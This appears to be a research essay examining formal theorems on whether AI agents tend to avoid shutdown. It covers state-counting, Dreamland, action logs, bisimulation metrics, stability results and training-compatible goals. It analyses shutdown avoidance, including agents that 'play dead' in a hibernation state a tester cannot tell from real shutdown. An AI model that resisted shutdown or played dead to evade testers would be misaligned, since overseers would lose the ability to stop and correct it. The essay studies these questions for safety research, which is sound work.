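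A description can also leave out something the agent does control. Suppose environment 1 contains a lamp that the agent can leave on or off on its way to any final state. Listing the lamp gives two final states after shutdown and four after continuing, so continuing is still best for two thirds of goals. But the fork now has four permanent options, which raises its POWER from 2/3 to 4/5, above the 3/4 of the fork in environment 2. If environment 2 also has a lamp, listing it reverses the order again. Listing a detail in only one of two environments therefore distorts the comparison between them, even though adding it to both sides of a choice can leave the majority unchanged.

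Turner and colleagues made a choice of this kind when they modelled Pac-Man. Their "game over" state shows the final configuration of the maze, so deaths in different places are different terminal states. The alternatives to immediate death therefore include later deaths, and the theorem implies only that most goals favour not dying yet. If every death led to the same blank screen, no goal would strictly favour immediate death, because an agent that maximises average reward would lose nothing by surviving for now, provided it could still reach a ghost later.

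### Dreamland

Thorstad bases an objection on this dependence on states. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can enter either of two small rooms or shut down. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states that each stand for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. The agent can move from any Dreamland state to any other in one step but can never leave.

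The construction also works in environment 1. Suppose Dreamland has three states and the agent can stay in any of them for any length of time. Swapping the fork with the state where the agent enters Dreamland, and a and b with the other two, turns each plan for continuing into a plan for Dreamland with the same timing. The agent can also stay in the entry state forever, which matches no plan for continuing, so the menu for entering Dreamland contains a copy of the menu for continuing and at least one more plan.

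The agent never returns to the start and has no third action, so Proposition 6.9 applies at every discount rate. For most reward distributions, entering Dreamland is optimal at least as often as continuing.

Entering Dreamland also counts as seeking POWER, even though the agent can never affect anything outside Dreamland once it enters. With independent uniform rewards, each state of the three-state Dreamland has POWER 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the fork. For an agent that maximises average reward, entering a Dreamland of a thousand states is best for 99.8% of goals.

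Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems face a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could easily remove the threat by teaching their agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer but points out that accepting it means giving up the counting argument. If replacing one shutdown state with a thousand similar ones makes no difference to behaviour, we can infer little about behaviour from the fact that shutdown was a single state. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of the argument, adds that the discussion must then turn to how agents evaluate states, where most of the results no longer help.

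Even if most goals favour Dreamland, building it would be a poor safety measure. The theorem counts every assignment of rewards, including those that put the highest reward on one particular way of counting sheep. There is no evident reason why rewarding a model for passing software tests would make it favour one idle process over another. The goals counted may therefore not resemble the goals that training produces, which also weakens the original prediction.

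The answer that agents would value the Dreamland states alike seems more plausible, and similar values can have a large effect even if they aren't exactly equal. Suppose each goal's base value for Dreamland is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and no Dreamland state exceeds that base value by more than 0.05. If the rewards for a and b are independent and uniform over the same range, Dreamland is best for at most 38% of goals, however many states it has.

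In the retargetability theorem's terms, this answer restricts the set of parameters Θ. Swapping the rewards of a and one Dreamland state usually produces a goal that values one way of counting sheep very differently from the rest. Such a goal is no longer in Θ, so the swap argument fails. A defender could argue that the results of continuing differ in ways that matter to most goals, while idle processes don't. That may well be true, but it is a claim about goals, and the environment's symmetry cannot support it.

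Separate environments make the problem worse, because a developer can add idle processes to one and not the others. If shutdown in environment 2 offers a choice of nine idle processes, continuing is best for only 1/4 of goals there, but still for 2/3 in environment 1. The share of goals for which continuing is best in both environments falls from 1/2 to 1/6. A shared outcome set could merge the nine processes into "off", but ten thousand separate lists have no common rule for merging outcomes.

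### Adding a log of past actions

Unlike Dreamland, which changes what the agent can do, another construction only lengthens the description of each state. It adds a log of every action the agent has taken so far, and the log has no effect on anything else.

Two routes to the same situation now end in different states, so no state recurs. If every state has the same number of available actions, the environment becomes a tree that branches equally at every point. If the tree is infinite, all its subtrees have the same shape, so every state has the same POWER when rewards are independent and identically distributed. If the tree stops after a fixed number of steps, only states at the same depth have equal POWER, but any two actions from the same state still lead to states with equal POWER.

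This gives the same tie as when observation histories also recorded button presses. Two steps with two buttons are enough to produce it in environment 1, because the log splits off-1 into two states, which leaves two final states on each side.

Turner's post *MDPs are not subjective* addresses this objection, which a critic had raised against the theory. In discussions around the post, he and the critic agreed on most of the mathematics. Turner accepted that the majority disappears for goals defined over the logged states, but pointed out that these are different goals. The goals of the original environment still exist in the logged one, and they favour the same actions as before because they ignore the log.

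Goals that ignore the log become rare as the number of steps grows. If each final state has a reward of 0 or 1, there are 16 possible goals after two steps, and 8 of them ignore the log. After ten steps there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible goals, and still only 8 ignore it.

The critic found it absurd that a tiny, inert addition to an environment could remove a general tendency to seek power, and suggested giving simpler goals more weight. Most goals that depend on a long log take far more information to specify than goals that ignore it. Turner replied that some goals that depend on the log are also simple, such as one that rewards any history beginning with a given action, so it isn't obvious that the weighting would work. Weighting goals by simplicity also replaces counting all goals equally with an assumption about which goals are likely.

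Turner also objected that the log is physically odd, because it keeps recording the agent's choices after the agent has been destroyed. A security camera wouldn't do that. Suppose a camera records the buttons in environment 1 for ten steps, but only while the agent is running. Shutting down at once then leads to one final state, and continuing leads to 2⁹ = 512. If the rewards are distinct, continuing is best for 99.8% of the reorderings. Stopping the log at shutdown therefore makes the majority much larger, instead of removing it as the continuing log does.

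Some environments already contain such a log. A complete description of the present reveals every past action if the environment is deterministic, each state has only one possible predecessor, and different actions always have different effects. The last condition fails if shutdown stops the agent's computer, but it can hold if shutdown only disconnects the computer and leaves it running, since the agent's later choices still leave traces in its memory. A very detailed physical description could then produce a tie. Turner noted that this requires the agent to observe the full state; with partial observation, reversible dynamics aren't enough to remove the majority.

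### Fixing the description by the agent's inputs

The critic claimed more broadly that the results depend on subjective modelling choices, since one could imagine that a single state is really a million states that look alike to us. Turner once agreed, but he argues in *MDPs are not subjective* that the agent's implementation and the task's dynamics determine the right description.

A trained policy receives observations and outputs actions in particular formats. In Pac-Man, the observations might be game screens and the actions joystick directions. If the next observation depends only on the current one and the latest action, these formats and the game's rules define a Markov decision process, with no further choice about what counts as a state. The claim that death by the red ghost is really 5 googolplex terminal states is therefore a checkable claim about the agent's inputs, and it is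 false.

This is a good answer to the invented states. The dynamics include who controls the outcome, which also explains why the table at the start of this section has different results for ten off states depending on whether the agent or chance picks. But Dreamland is still a counterexample, because if developers really give an agent a thousand distinguishable idle states, those states are part of the correct description.

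Another participant replied that the choice of input format is itself subjective. Turner answered that the format is an empirical fact about the agent that developers build, and that different agents may have different formats. He thought it plausible that reasonable formats would lead to similar predictions, but did not claim to have shown this.

Turner also set aside the question of how people express reward functions in practice. Two screens may be different inputs even though no realistic reward function would score them differently. The encoding determines which goals are possible, and the theorems' claims about most goals also depend on counting all of those goals equally.

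### One input format for many environments

A network that receives text from every environment seems to be a favourable case for Turner's reply, because the text can serve as a common state space. This partly settles how states are counted, since a modeller can't split one transcript into a million states, or merge two different transcripts, without departing from what the network receives.

But a language model's input normally includes its own earlier replies, which are its actions, so the format that was supposed to exclude arbitrary descriptions contains an action log. Whether this log produces a majority for continuing depends on what the surrounding software does at shutdown. If the software stops calling the model, the log behaves like the security camera's record, and the majority for continuing is very large. If the software keeps requesting replies and adding them to the transcript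 but otherwise ignores them, there are as many possible transcripts after shutdown as after continuing, so there is no majority.

The critic gave a similar example of a sales chatbot whose state is all the text so far. If the chatbot can keep adding messages after the customer has closed the browser window, POWER is the same at every comparable point in the conversation. Turner agreed that most goals over such transcripts favour no particular kind of message. The critic responded that a capable chatbot rewarded for payments might still send text that takes over computers. This goal could favour sending such text even though an equal number of permuted goals favour the opposite choice, so a tie in the count is not evidence that a trained system is safe.

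Small differences in procedure can also turn shutdown into a kind of Dreamland. Suppose environment 1 asks the model for a one-word note when it shuts down, chosen from a thousand words, and adds the note to the final transcript. Shutdown now has a thousand final transcripts, and continuing has two. If the rewards are distinct, shutdown is best for 99.8% of their reorderings. In environment 2, which asks for no note, continuing is still best for three quarters. Both environments use text, and the model's inputs are as Turner's reply requires. Most reorderings nevertheless favor shutdown in environment 1 and continuing in environment 2, though few people would conclude that asking for a note makes a model want to shut down.

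Pixels avoid part of this problem because pressing a useless button usually leaves no trace on the screen, so different action sequences can lead to the same state. But a single screen, like a transcript, can omit information that affects what happens next, so it isn't always a full Markov state. Turner expected the same point to hold for partially observable environments, and the agent's inputs are still definite there. But a counting argument also requires choosing whether goals rank single images, histories of images, or histories that include actions, and the earlier counts showed that the size of the majority depends on that choice.

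A common format therefore gives states in every environment the same data type, but it does not make them describe the same kinds of things. One transcript may record a repaired repository and another a hotel booking, and the amount of detail in each depends on the design of the tools. The network may also treat different inputs as nearly the same situation. For example, it may represent two differently worded error messages in almost the same way, and any goal it has may depend on those internal features rather than on the exact text.

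### Whether any description is privileged

Dreamland and the action log are counterexamples to the idea that what most goals favour in a situation is independent of how the situation is described. The proofs remain correct in each environment as described. But the claim "most goals favour staying in operation" is incomplete until someone specifies which situations count as different states. For a collection of environments, that specification has to cover all of them, or differences in the level of detail will look like differences in incentives.

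Some descriptions are still better than others. Some are false, like the one that lets Pac-Man choose among 5 googolplex deaths. Others may contain distinctions that make no difference to the agent. For a single known goal, we can merge two states that have the same reward and lead to matching futures without changing optimal behaviour. The description that remains after all such mergers is a reasonable candidate for the right one.

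The theorems can't use that description directly, because they cover every goal, and for any two states some goal gives them different rewards. Choosing a coarser list therefore means restricting the goals, as Turner and Tadepalli did when they replaced screens with four types of item in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Justifying such a restriction requires evidence about the agent. Answering Thorstad's further objection, that permuting goals shows little about how actual agents behave, requires such evidence too. Situations in different environments will also rarely match exactly, so merging them requires some measure of how far apart they are.

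## Proofs about environments that are nearly alike

The simplest match is between environment 1 and a twin with the same structure but different names for its states and actions. Each state has one counterpart in the twin, and matching actions lead to matching states with the same probabilities. Every visit distribution in one environment is then a rearrangement of one in the other. If matching states also have the same reward, matching plans have the same value.

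POWER averages these values, so matching states have the same POWER as long as we relabel the distribution of reward functions in the same way. Otherwise their POWER can differ, because it depends on the scale of the rewards. Counts of goals match even without this condition, because the relabelling turns each orbit into another orbit of the same size. The 80 to 40 majority in environment 1 is therefore also 80 to 40 in the twin.

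The relabelling preserves structure but not meaning. Suppose that, in the twin, continuing leads to a single final state, while shutting down leads to a choice of two power-saving modes. The twin's structure still matches environment 1 exactly, but the majority now favours shutting down.

### Matching environments of different sizes

Environments 1 and 2 have different numbers of states, so no one-to-one relabelling exists, but they can still match exactly for a particular goal. *ExTra* (Santara, Madan and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition of *bisimulation*, under which two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states.

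Suppose a and c have reward 1, while b, d and e have reward 0.5 and all other states have 0. Then d and e are bisimilar, and merging them turns environment 2 into environment 1. (The fork in environment 1 again needs a duplicate third action, this time one that leads to b.)

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, prove that such mergers don't change how long near-optimal policies can take to shut down, provided shutdown states merge only with each other. Splitting the state off-1 into a thousand equivalent states can therefore change a count of goals without changing how long these policies can take to shut down.

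Exact bisimulation is fragile, since lowering the reward of e to 0.4 is enough to break the match. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replace the yes-or-no relation with a distance, the bisimulation metric. In one common form, it satisfies

d(s, s′) = maxₐ { |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + γ W(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) },

where P(s, a) gives the probabilities of the next states after action a. W is the lowest cost of turning one set of probabilities into the other, if moving probability between two states costs the distance between them. The distance thus appears on both sides of the equation. To compute it, one can start with all distances at zero and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. At any discount rate below 1, the results converge.

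If e has reward 0.4 and γ = 0.5, the rewards of b and e differ by 0.1 at every step, so the distance between b and e is 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. The distance between the forks is half of that, 0.1, and the distance between the starts is half of the forks' distance, 0.05.

There are several ways to turn distances between states into a distance between environments. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) places the two environments side by side, as in the joined environment, and takes the distance between their starting states, which is 0.05 here. Gunter and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any state to its nearest counterpart in the other environment. Here it is 0.2, because e is 0.2 from b, its nearest counterpart in environment 1.

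The formula compares the same action in both states, so both states must have the same actions, as Visús, García and Fernández (2021) note in *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*. The lax bisimulation metric removes this requirement. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, describe it as a game between two players. A challenger picks one of the two states and an action there. A matcher replies with an action in the other state and decides how to pair up the possible next states. The challenger then collects the difference in reward, and play continues from the next pair of states. The distance is the challenger's total discounted payoff when both play optimally. With this metric, the fork in environment 1 doesn't need a duplicate action.

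### When shutdown is already optimal

Gunter and colleagues ask whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will also shut down in a similar one. They designate a set of *safe states*, such as shutdown states, that the agent can't leave once it enters. An environment is safe for given values of N and ε if every policy within ε of optimal reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average, wherever it starts. A policy is within ε of optimal if its value from every state is less than ε below the best attainable value.

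Environment 1 can't meet this definition unless a and b also count as safe, because an agent that starts in a never leaves. A simpler example has two states, "on" with reward 0 and "off" with reward 1, and a button that turns the agent off. At γ = 0.9, the best attainable value from "on" is 9. A policy that presses the button with probability q at each step shuts down after 1/q steps on average. If its value is less than 1 below the best, q must be above 0.44, so it shuts down within 2.25 steps on average.

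If the button now fails one time in a hundred, policies within 0.5 of the new optimum take at most 1.6 steps on average. They are faster because the margin is half as wide as before, which excludes the slowest policies.

The theorem covers such changes in general. If an environment is safe for N and ε, there is some distance δ such that every environment closer than δ is safe for N + 1 and ε/2, provided that the safe states in the new environment are isolated, meaning that every other state there is more than √δ away from every safe state. Gunter and colleagues summarise this condition as excluding policies that "play dead", but formally it restricts the new environment's states rather than its policies. A small enough δ can reduce the extra step to any positive fraction of a step and keep the margin as close to ε as desired.

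The proof first merges bisimilar states in the original environment. If δ is less than half the smallest distance between the remaining states, each state in the new environment has exactly one close counterpart. Because counterparts are close, their transition probabilities are nearly equal. Small changes in these probabilities change the expected number of steps to shutdown only slightly, so for small enough δ that number rises by at most one.

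The theorem also depends on an unstated assumption that the safe states in the two environments correspond. Suppose an environment has two shutdown states, both labelled safe, and optimal policies go to the one with the higher reward. A second environment is identical except that only the lower-reward state is labelled safe. The two environments are at distance zero, and the second environment's safe state can be isolated, but optimal policies never reach it. Someone therefore still has to decide which states count as shutdown in each environment.

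Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the result may cover little in practice. The permitted distance δ may be extremely small, and the proof doesn't apply to changes that break the correspondence between states. The distance also depends on the scale of the rewards, so doubling every reward can put an environment far from its original even though optimal behaviour stays the same.

The definition of safety is also narrow. An agent can resist shutdown for a while and still meet it. Any environment also becomes safe for N if every transition is given a 1/N chance of leading to a safe state, though few people would call a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown at each step a solution.

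### Playing dead

Without the isolation condition, an arbitrarily small change can prevent shutdown altogether. Gunter and colleagues start with an environment whose only safe state is terminal and has reward 0. They add a hibernation state in which one action earns a tiny reward δ and has probability δ of returning the agent to a state with positive value. Every transition that led to the terminal state now leads to hibernation.

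For rewards between 0 and 1, the distance between hibernation and the terminal state is at most δ/(1 − γ + γδ). With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.001, this is just under 0.01. An agent that keeps choosing the escape action stays in hibernation for 1,000 steps on average before resuming its activity. Under the bisimulation metric, this is nearly the same as shutting down, because events so far in the future have little effect on discounted value. Gunter and colleagues compare this behavior to that of digital organisms that appeared to play dead in evolution experiments.

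In this construction, no policy can reach the terminal state, because every route that led to it leads to hibernation instead. The construction resembles an off switch that doesn't work more than an agent that chooses to deceive. If the original routes stayed open alongside the new ones, an optimal agent would still choose hibernation because it has slightly more value, but the difference is small enough that some near-optimal policies would shut down properly.

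The isolation condition could easily fail for software agents. A suspended process that might resume much later is close to one that has ended, and a tester who watches for a few minutes can't tell them apart.

### A fixed policy in slightly different situations

The second result of Gunter and colleagues no longer assumes near-optimality and considers one fixed policy, with a language model in mind. A state consists of the model's *embedding* of its input (the list of numbers that one of its layers computes) and facts about the world that the model can't observe. The actions are the tokens the model can produce. The policy must be differentiable with a bounded derivative, so that a small change in the embedding produces a limited change in the action probabilities.

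Safety is now the probability that the model eventually reaches a safe state. This definition suits language models better than the earlier one because they usually give every token a nonzero probability and so can rarely guarantee any behaviour. The probability also doesn't depend on a reward function, and developers can estimate it by running the model many times in a sandbox.

The size of a change to the environment has two parts. One adds up all the changes in transition probabilities. The other adds up how far the embeddings move, multiplied by half the number of states and by the bound on the policy's derivative. For sufficiently small changes, the probability of shutdown falls by less than the size of the change times

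(1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of safe states).

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which the model can still reach a safe state. Roughly, it measures how slowly the model reaches one. A model that shuts down with probability 0.1 at each step has λ = 0.9. With one safe state, the multiplier is 110, so a change of size 0.001 lowers the probability of shutdown by less than 0.11. At λ = 0.99, the multiplier is 10,100, so the bound for the same change is greater than 1 and therefore not useful.

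Large environments make this worse because the changes add up. Suppose there are 10,000 states, and in each of them one action has 0.0001 of its probability shifted to a different next state. The changes then have a total size of 2, which is far too large for the bound to be informative. Small changes can also greatly increase the probability of shutdown. If a model would otherwise run forever, adding any fixed chance of shutdown at each step, however small, raises the probability of eventual shutdown from 0 to 1.

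This theorem allows the states' embeddings to change but not the number of states, since its measure of change pairs each old embedding with a new one. It therefore applies to a slight rewording of a user's query, but not to a change from environment 1 to environment 2. It does help when the same environments are sampled in different proportions. The overall probability of shutdown is a weighted average over starting situations, so it changes only in proportion to the change in the weights.

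Gunter and colleagues also expect the bound to become less useful as models improve. A more capable model may be better at distinguishing tests from deployment, which would move their embeddings further apart. Developers could at least measure that distance directly.

### What the distance implies for values and policies

Work on transfer learning, in which an agent reuses in one environment what it learned in another, has developed these metrics further. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) applies the formula directly to a pair of states, one from each of two environments. The paper provides the general tools that a theorem about several environments would need, though it does not address power-seeking or shutdown.

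They prove that the optimal values of two states differ by at most the distance between them, even if the states belong to different environments. The distance is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from a state in environment A to one in environment C is at most the sum of their distances to any state in environment B. A developer could therefore bound the distance between states in training and deployment by measuring how far each is from a state in a simulation. But these distances add up, so a chain of a thousand environments, each slightly different from the last, can connect two that have little in common.

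Tao and colleagues also bound the loss from reusing a policy. Suppose f assigns each state in the new environment a counterpart in the old one, and the agent acts in each new state as it would have acted in the counterpart. The most value it can lose compared with an optimal policy in the new environment is

(2/(1 − γ)) × D + ((1 + γ)/(1 − γ)) × L.

D is the largest distance between a new state and its counterpart, and L is the most value the policy loses in the old environment. At γ = 0.9, the bound multiplies D by 20 and L by 19. If the policy is optimal in the old environment and every new state is within 0.01 of its counterpart, the policy loses at most 0.2 in the new environment.

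They tested the bound on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, running 100 trials at each of nine discount rates. The actual loss never exceeded the bound, but it sometimes exceeded the figure given by an earlier similarity measure. In *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the same researchers extend the results to environments with different actions, using a second mapping to translate each action. They also use the metric to choose simulations for training a wireless network controller.

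A small loss of value doesn't determine whether the agent shuts down, though. Hibernating instead of shutting down barely changes the value but changes whether the agent ever stops. To predict behaviour from values, we also need to know that the alternatives are clearly worse.

The bounds also grow without limit as γ approaches 1, which is where the power-seeking results about average reward apply. Zurek and colleagues define versions of the metrics without discounting, but the distances can be infinite. For example, two terminal states with different rewards are infinitely far apart because the difference between them accumulates forever. Their guarantee for average-reward problems requires the best long-run average to be the same from every state. Environment 1 meets this requirement only if off-1, a and b all have the same reward.

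These comparisons between environments also assume direct access to the underlying states, as *BIFROST* (2026) points out. An agent that sees only part of a database doesn't have that access.

### One goal or every goal

All these metrics compare environments under rewards specified in advance, while the power-seeking theorems cover every permutation of the rewards. Environments that are close under one set of rewards may be far apart under another. Differences in transitions count only if they lead to differences in reward, so if every state in both environments has the same reward, the distance is zero whatever the transitions are.

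Permuting rewards can move two environments further apart. Environments 1 and 2 from the earlier comparison are an example. When e had reward 0.4, their starting states were 0.05 apart. Swapping the rewards of off-1 and b in environment 1, and of their counterparts off-2 and e in environment 2, raises that distance to 0.25, even if the lax metric re-pairs the actions. State d still has reward 0.5, but environment 1's fork now leads only to rewards of 1 and 0, so d no longer has a close match there.

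A result about most goals therefore needs environments that stay close under every permutation. This rules out merging states, because some goal distinguishes any two of them. What remains is essentially a one-to-one correspondence with slightly different transitions, and here one of Tao and colleagues' bounds does help. For two environments with the same states, actions and rewards, it limits the distance between matching states to

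γRτ/(1 − γ)²,

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest reward and τ is the largest share of probability that any action sends to different next states. Permuting the rewards changes neither R nor τ, so the bound covers a whole orbit at once.

In environment 1, with γ = 0.9 and independent uniform rewards, continuing is optimal for 65% of goals. If another environment moves at most a thousandth of each action's probability to different states, the bound is 0.09, so the gap between the values of continuing and shutting down can change by at most 0.18. Continuing is ahead by more than that for 63% of goals, so it remains optimal for at least 63% of goals in every such environment.

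This result covers most goals in nearby environments, but only under a particular distribution of goals and for very small changes. If the agent slips at the fork one time in ten, the bound is 9 on a scale where no value exceeds 10, which is too large to guarantee anything. The bound is even weaker for the two versions of Xiaomi's coding environments, with and without network access. One download command has a completely different result in each, so τ equals 1 even though most commands work the same way in both. Zurek and colleagues note that taking the maximum over all actions makes such metrics overly pessimistic about any particular policy.

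The stronger claim, that a majority exists in *every* orbit, can fail after even a tiny change to the environment. With average reward, slipping one time in ten at the fork reversed the 80 to 40 majority in environment 1 for one set of rewards. A slip with any probability p does the same for the rewards 0, −1, −K, −K² and −K³ if K is larger than 1/p. If the agent slips once in a million attempts, K = 10 million is enough.

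## Proofs about goals learned in training

A one-in-a-million slip reverses the majority in environment 1 only under a peculiar set of rewards, and the results so far don't show whether training would ever produce such a goal. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training, then ask what most of those goals favour in a situation the agent has never met.

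Krakovna and Kramar's proof applies Theorem 3.6, the retargetability theorem, with the agent's learned goal as the parameter. In the *Montezuma's Revenge* analysis, the parameter was the reward that developers choose for training. Krakovna and Kramar hold that reward fixed, and the goal the agent learns may differ from it.

### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar divide the environment's states into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. A reward function is *training-compatible* if the trained agent's action in every visited state is optimal under it. If training succeeded, the developers' reward function is compatible, but many others usually are too.

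One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Everything the agent did in training fit both a goal of reaching the coin and a goal of reaching the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation even though all its training feedback was correct.

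Krakovna and Kramar then assume that training is equally likely to produce each compatible goal. There are infinitely many compatible reward functions, so "equally likely" needs a more exact definition. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, suggests limiting the range of the rewards and rounding them, which leaves a finite set.

### Exchanging rewards in a new situation

The analysis concerns an agent in an unvisited state where one action is certain to shut it down and the others lead elsewhere. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, whereas in the 2021 theorems, an agent that shuts down keeps collecting the reward of its final state forever.

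Some of the other states are *recurrent*, meaning the agent has a policy that is certain to bring it back. The proof compares the single visit to shutdown with the discounted number of visits the agent can make to a recurrent state, counting a visit at the next step as 1.

Suppose environment 1 is the new situation. An agent that continues can reach a on its second step and stay there, so its discounted number of visits to a is γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ). This is 9 at γ = 0.9 and above 1 whenever γ is above 0.5. Let off-1 have reward 1, a have reward 0.1, and the fork and b have reward 0. At γ = 0.9, shutting down is worth 1 and continuing to a is worth 0.9 (leaving out a factor of γ that both share), so the agent shuts down. If the rewards of off-1 and a are swapped, shutting down is worth 0.1 and continuing is worth 9, so the agent continues.

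The exchange always works in this direction. If shutdown was optimal, one visit to off-1 was worth at least as much as more than one visit to a, so off-1 must have had the higher reward. After the exchange, a has the higher reward and still gets more visits. Exchanging off-1 with b works the same way but produces a different goal, because the high reward ends up at b. Neither exchange affects a state visited in training, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new goals are still training-compatible.

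If n recurrent states have a discounted visit count above 1, then in every orbit at least n times as many compatible goals avoid shutdown as choose it. Excluding ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals therefore avoid shutdown. Environment 1 has n = 2 and environment 2 has n = 3, so the guaranteed fractions are two thirds and three quarters, the same as before. As γ approaches 1, more recurrent states qualify and the guarantee becomes stronger.

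The convention about shutdown has a much larger effect than these fractions suggest. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, shutdown is best in environment 1 for about 35% of goals if the agent keeps collecting the reward of off-1, but for about 0.1% if it collects that reward once. Most of the tendency to avoid shutdown in this model therefore comes from how little reward the agent can get from shutdown, rather than from the number of alternatives.

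### The six assumptions

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions and hope that later work will relax some of them:

| Assumption | What it does in the argument |
|---|---|
| The agent learns a goal during training | Allows a reward function to represent the agent |
| Training picks the goal at random from the compatible ones | Turns a share of goals into a probability |
| The numbers of states and actions are finite | Makes every orbit finite |
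| No reward is negative | Ensures that extra steps never make continuing worse |
| The discount factor is high | Brings the visit count of at least one recurrent state above 1 |
| The agent can't reach any visited state from the new situation | Keeps the exchanges away from the training data |

The result depends on the fourth assumption. Suppose all the rewards in environment 1 are between −2 and −1, with γ = 0.9. Shutting down then has a discounted return of at least −2 and continuing has one of at most −10, so shutdown is optimal under every reordering. Adding 2 to every reward satisfies the assumption and makes continuing optimal under a majority of reorderings again. Training may provide no evidence about which version of the rewards is right. For example, if each training task ends with a single score, adding 2 to all the scores leaves the same actions optimal.

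The result also gives no guarantee for a language model whose state is the full transcript, because no state is recurrent and n is therefore 0.

### Why the new states must be separate

The last assumption matters most for training on many environments. Suppose an agent trains in environment 2, where it visits all six states, and is then placed in environment 1. A goal is a list of eleven rewards, as in the joined environment. The agent's behaviour in training constrains the six rewards for environment 2 but not the five for environment 1, so every reordering of those five is equally compatible with that behaviour.

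Therefore, nothing the agent learned in environment 2 affects the conclusion. Leaving out ties, at least two thirds of compatible goals avoid shutdown in environment 1, whether the agent learned to continue or to shut down at once in environment 2. The same guarantee would apply to an agent in its next environment even if it had shut down promptly in ten thousand separate training environments.

The argument fails if shutdown is the same state in both environments. The agent could then reach a visited state from the new situation, which the sixth assumption forbids. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and *a* would also change shutdown's reward in environment 2, so the behaviour the agent learned there might no longer be optimal.

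The proof needs a condition that Krakovna and Kramar do not list. They exclude routes from the new situation to visited states, but not routes from visited states to the new situation. Suppose an agent trained in a state called "work", where it could stay or leave, and it always stayed. Leaving leads to an unvisited state where the agent can shut down or enter a permanent running state. All six assumptions can hold here, but a goal that gives the running state a high reward would make leaving better than staying, so it doesn't fit an agent that always stayed.

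There are twelve ways to assign the rewards 5, 1, 0 and 0 to the four states. With γ = 0.9, five of them make staying at work optimal. Of those five, two favour shutdown in the new situation, one favours continuing and two are ties, which is the reverse of the majority the theorem predicts.

Ruling this out also requires that the agent be unable to reach the new states from the visited ones. Under both conditions, the result is about a joined environment in which the agent has trained in every part except one.

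### When environments share features

CoinRun is a poor example of this, although Krakovna and Kramar cite it as a case where training and test states are disjoint. If rewards in the altered levels could have taken any values, most compatible goals would have given the agent no reason to run to the end. It ran there anyway, presumably because it had learned to pursue something common to the old and new levels.

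Turner and Tadepalli attached rewards to item types instead of screens in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and one can do the same for training-compatible goals. Neither paper works through this combination, but a small example built from their definitions shows what changes.

Suppose all environments share two features. The first is 1 if the agent finished its task and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent is still running at the end and 0 if it has shut down. A goal consists of two weights, w₁ and w₂, and the agent receives the weighted sum of the features once, at its final state. In the new situation there is no task to finish, so shutdown has the features (0, 0) and every running outcome has the features (0, 1). Shutdown is worth 0 and continuing is worth w₂, so only the sign of w₂ determines which one the agent prefers.

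Now suppose that in one training environment the agent could finish its task and then either stop or keep running, and that a goal counts as compatible only if it makes the agent's choice strictly better than the alternative. If the agent stopped, w₂ must be negative, so no compatible goal avoids shutdown in the new situation, however many running outcomes there are. If the agent kept running, w₂ must be positive, so every compatible goal avoids shutdown.

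Negative weights don't cause the difference. Each attempt earns a single reward, so adding a large enough constant to every reward makes them all non-negative without changing any choice.

Other training choices constrain the weights less directly. If w₁ and w₂ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the shares are:

| What the agent chose in training | Constraint | Compatible goals that continue in the new situation |
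|---|---|---|
| Nothing that bears on the weights | None | 50% |
| To finish and stop rather than finish and keep running | w₂ < 0 | None |
| To finish and keep running rather than finish and stop | w₂ > 0 | All |
| To finish and keep running rather than stop unfinished | w₁ + w₂ > 0 | 75% |
| To finish and stop rather than stop unfinished, and to stop unfinished rather than finish and keep running | w₁ > 0 and w₁ + w₂ < 0 | None |

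The fourth row has the same structure as CoinRun. Finishing and running always occurred together in training, as the coin and the end of the level did in CoinRun, so training fixed only the sum of their weights. An agent that always had to keep running to finish its tasks may or may not value running for its own sake. In this row, it does under three quarters of the weightings compatible with training.

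In the last row, neither choice compares stopping with running when everything else is equal, but together they determine the sign of w₂. A general rule covers any finite set of strict choices that some goal fits. Each choice gives a difference, the features of the chosen outcome minus those of the rejected one. If some combination of these differences, with no negative multipliers, equals the features of continuing minus those of shutdown, every compatible goal continues. If such a combination equals the features of shutdown minus those of continuing, every compatible goal shuts down. Otherwise, some compatible goals continue and others shut down.

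Each new training environment can add differences to this list, and so can help determine what the agent will do in another environment. When every environment has its own list of rewards, training cannot determine what the agent will do in a new environment, no matter how many environments it includes.

Theorem 3.6 requires that permuted parameters remain allowed, and this condition fails here. If two running outcomes have the same features, every pair of weights gives them the same reward, so exchanging the rewards of shutdown and just one of them doesn't produce a possible goal. The two weights can exchange values, but if training has forced w₂ below zero, an exchange that makes w₂ positive produces a goal that no longer fits the training data.

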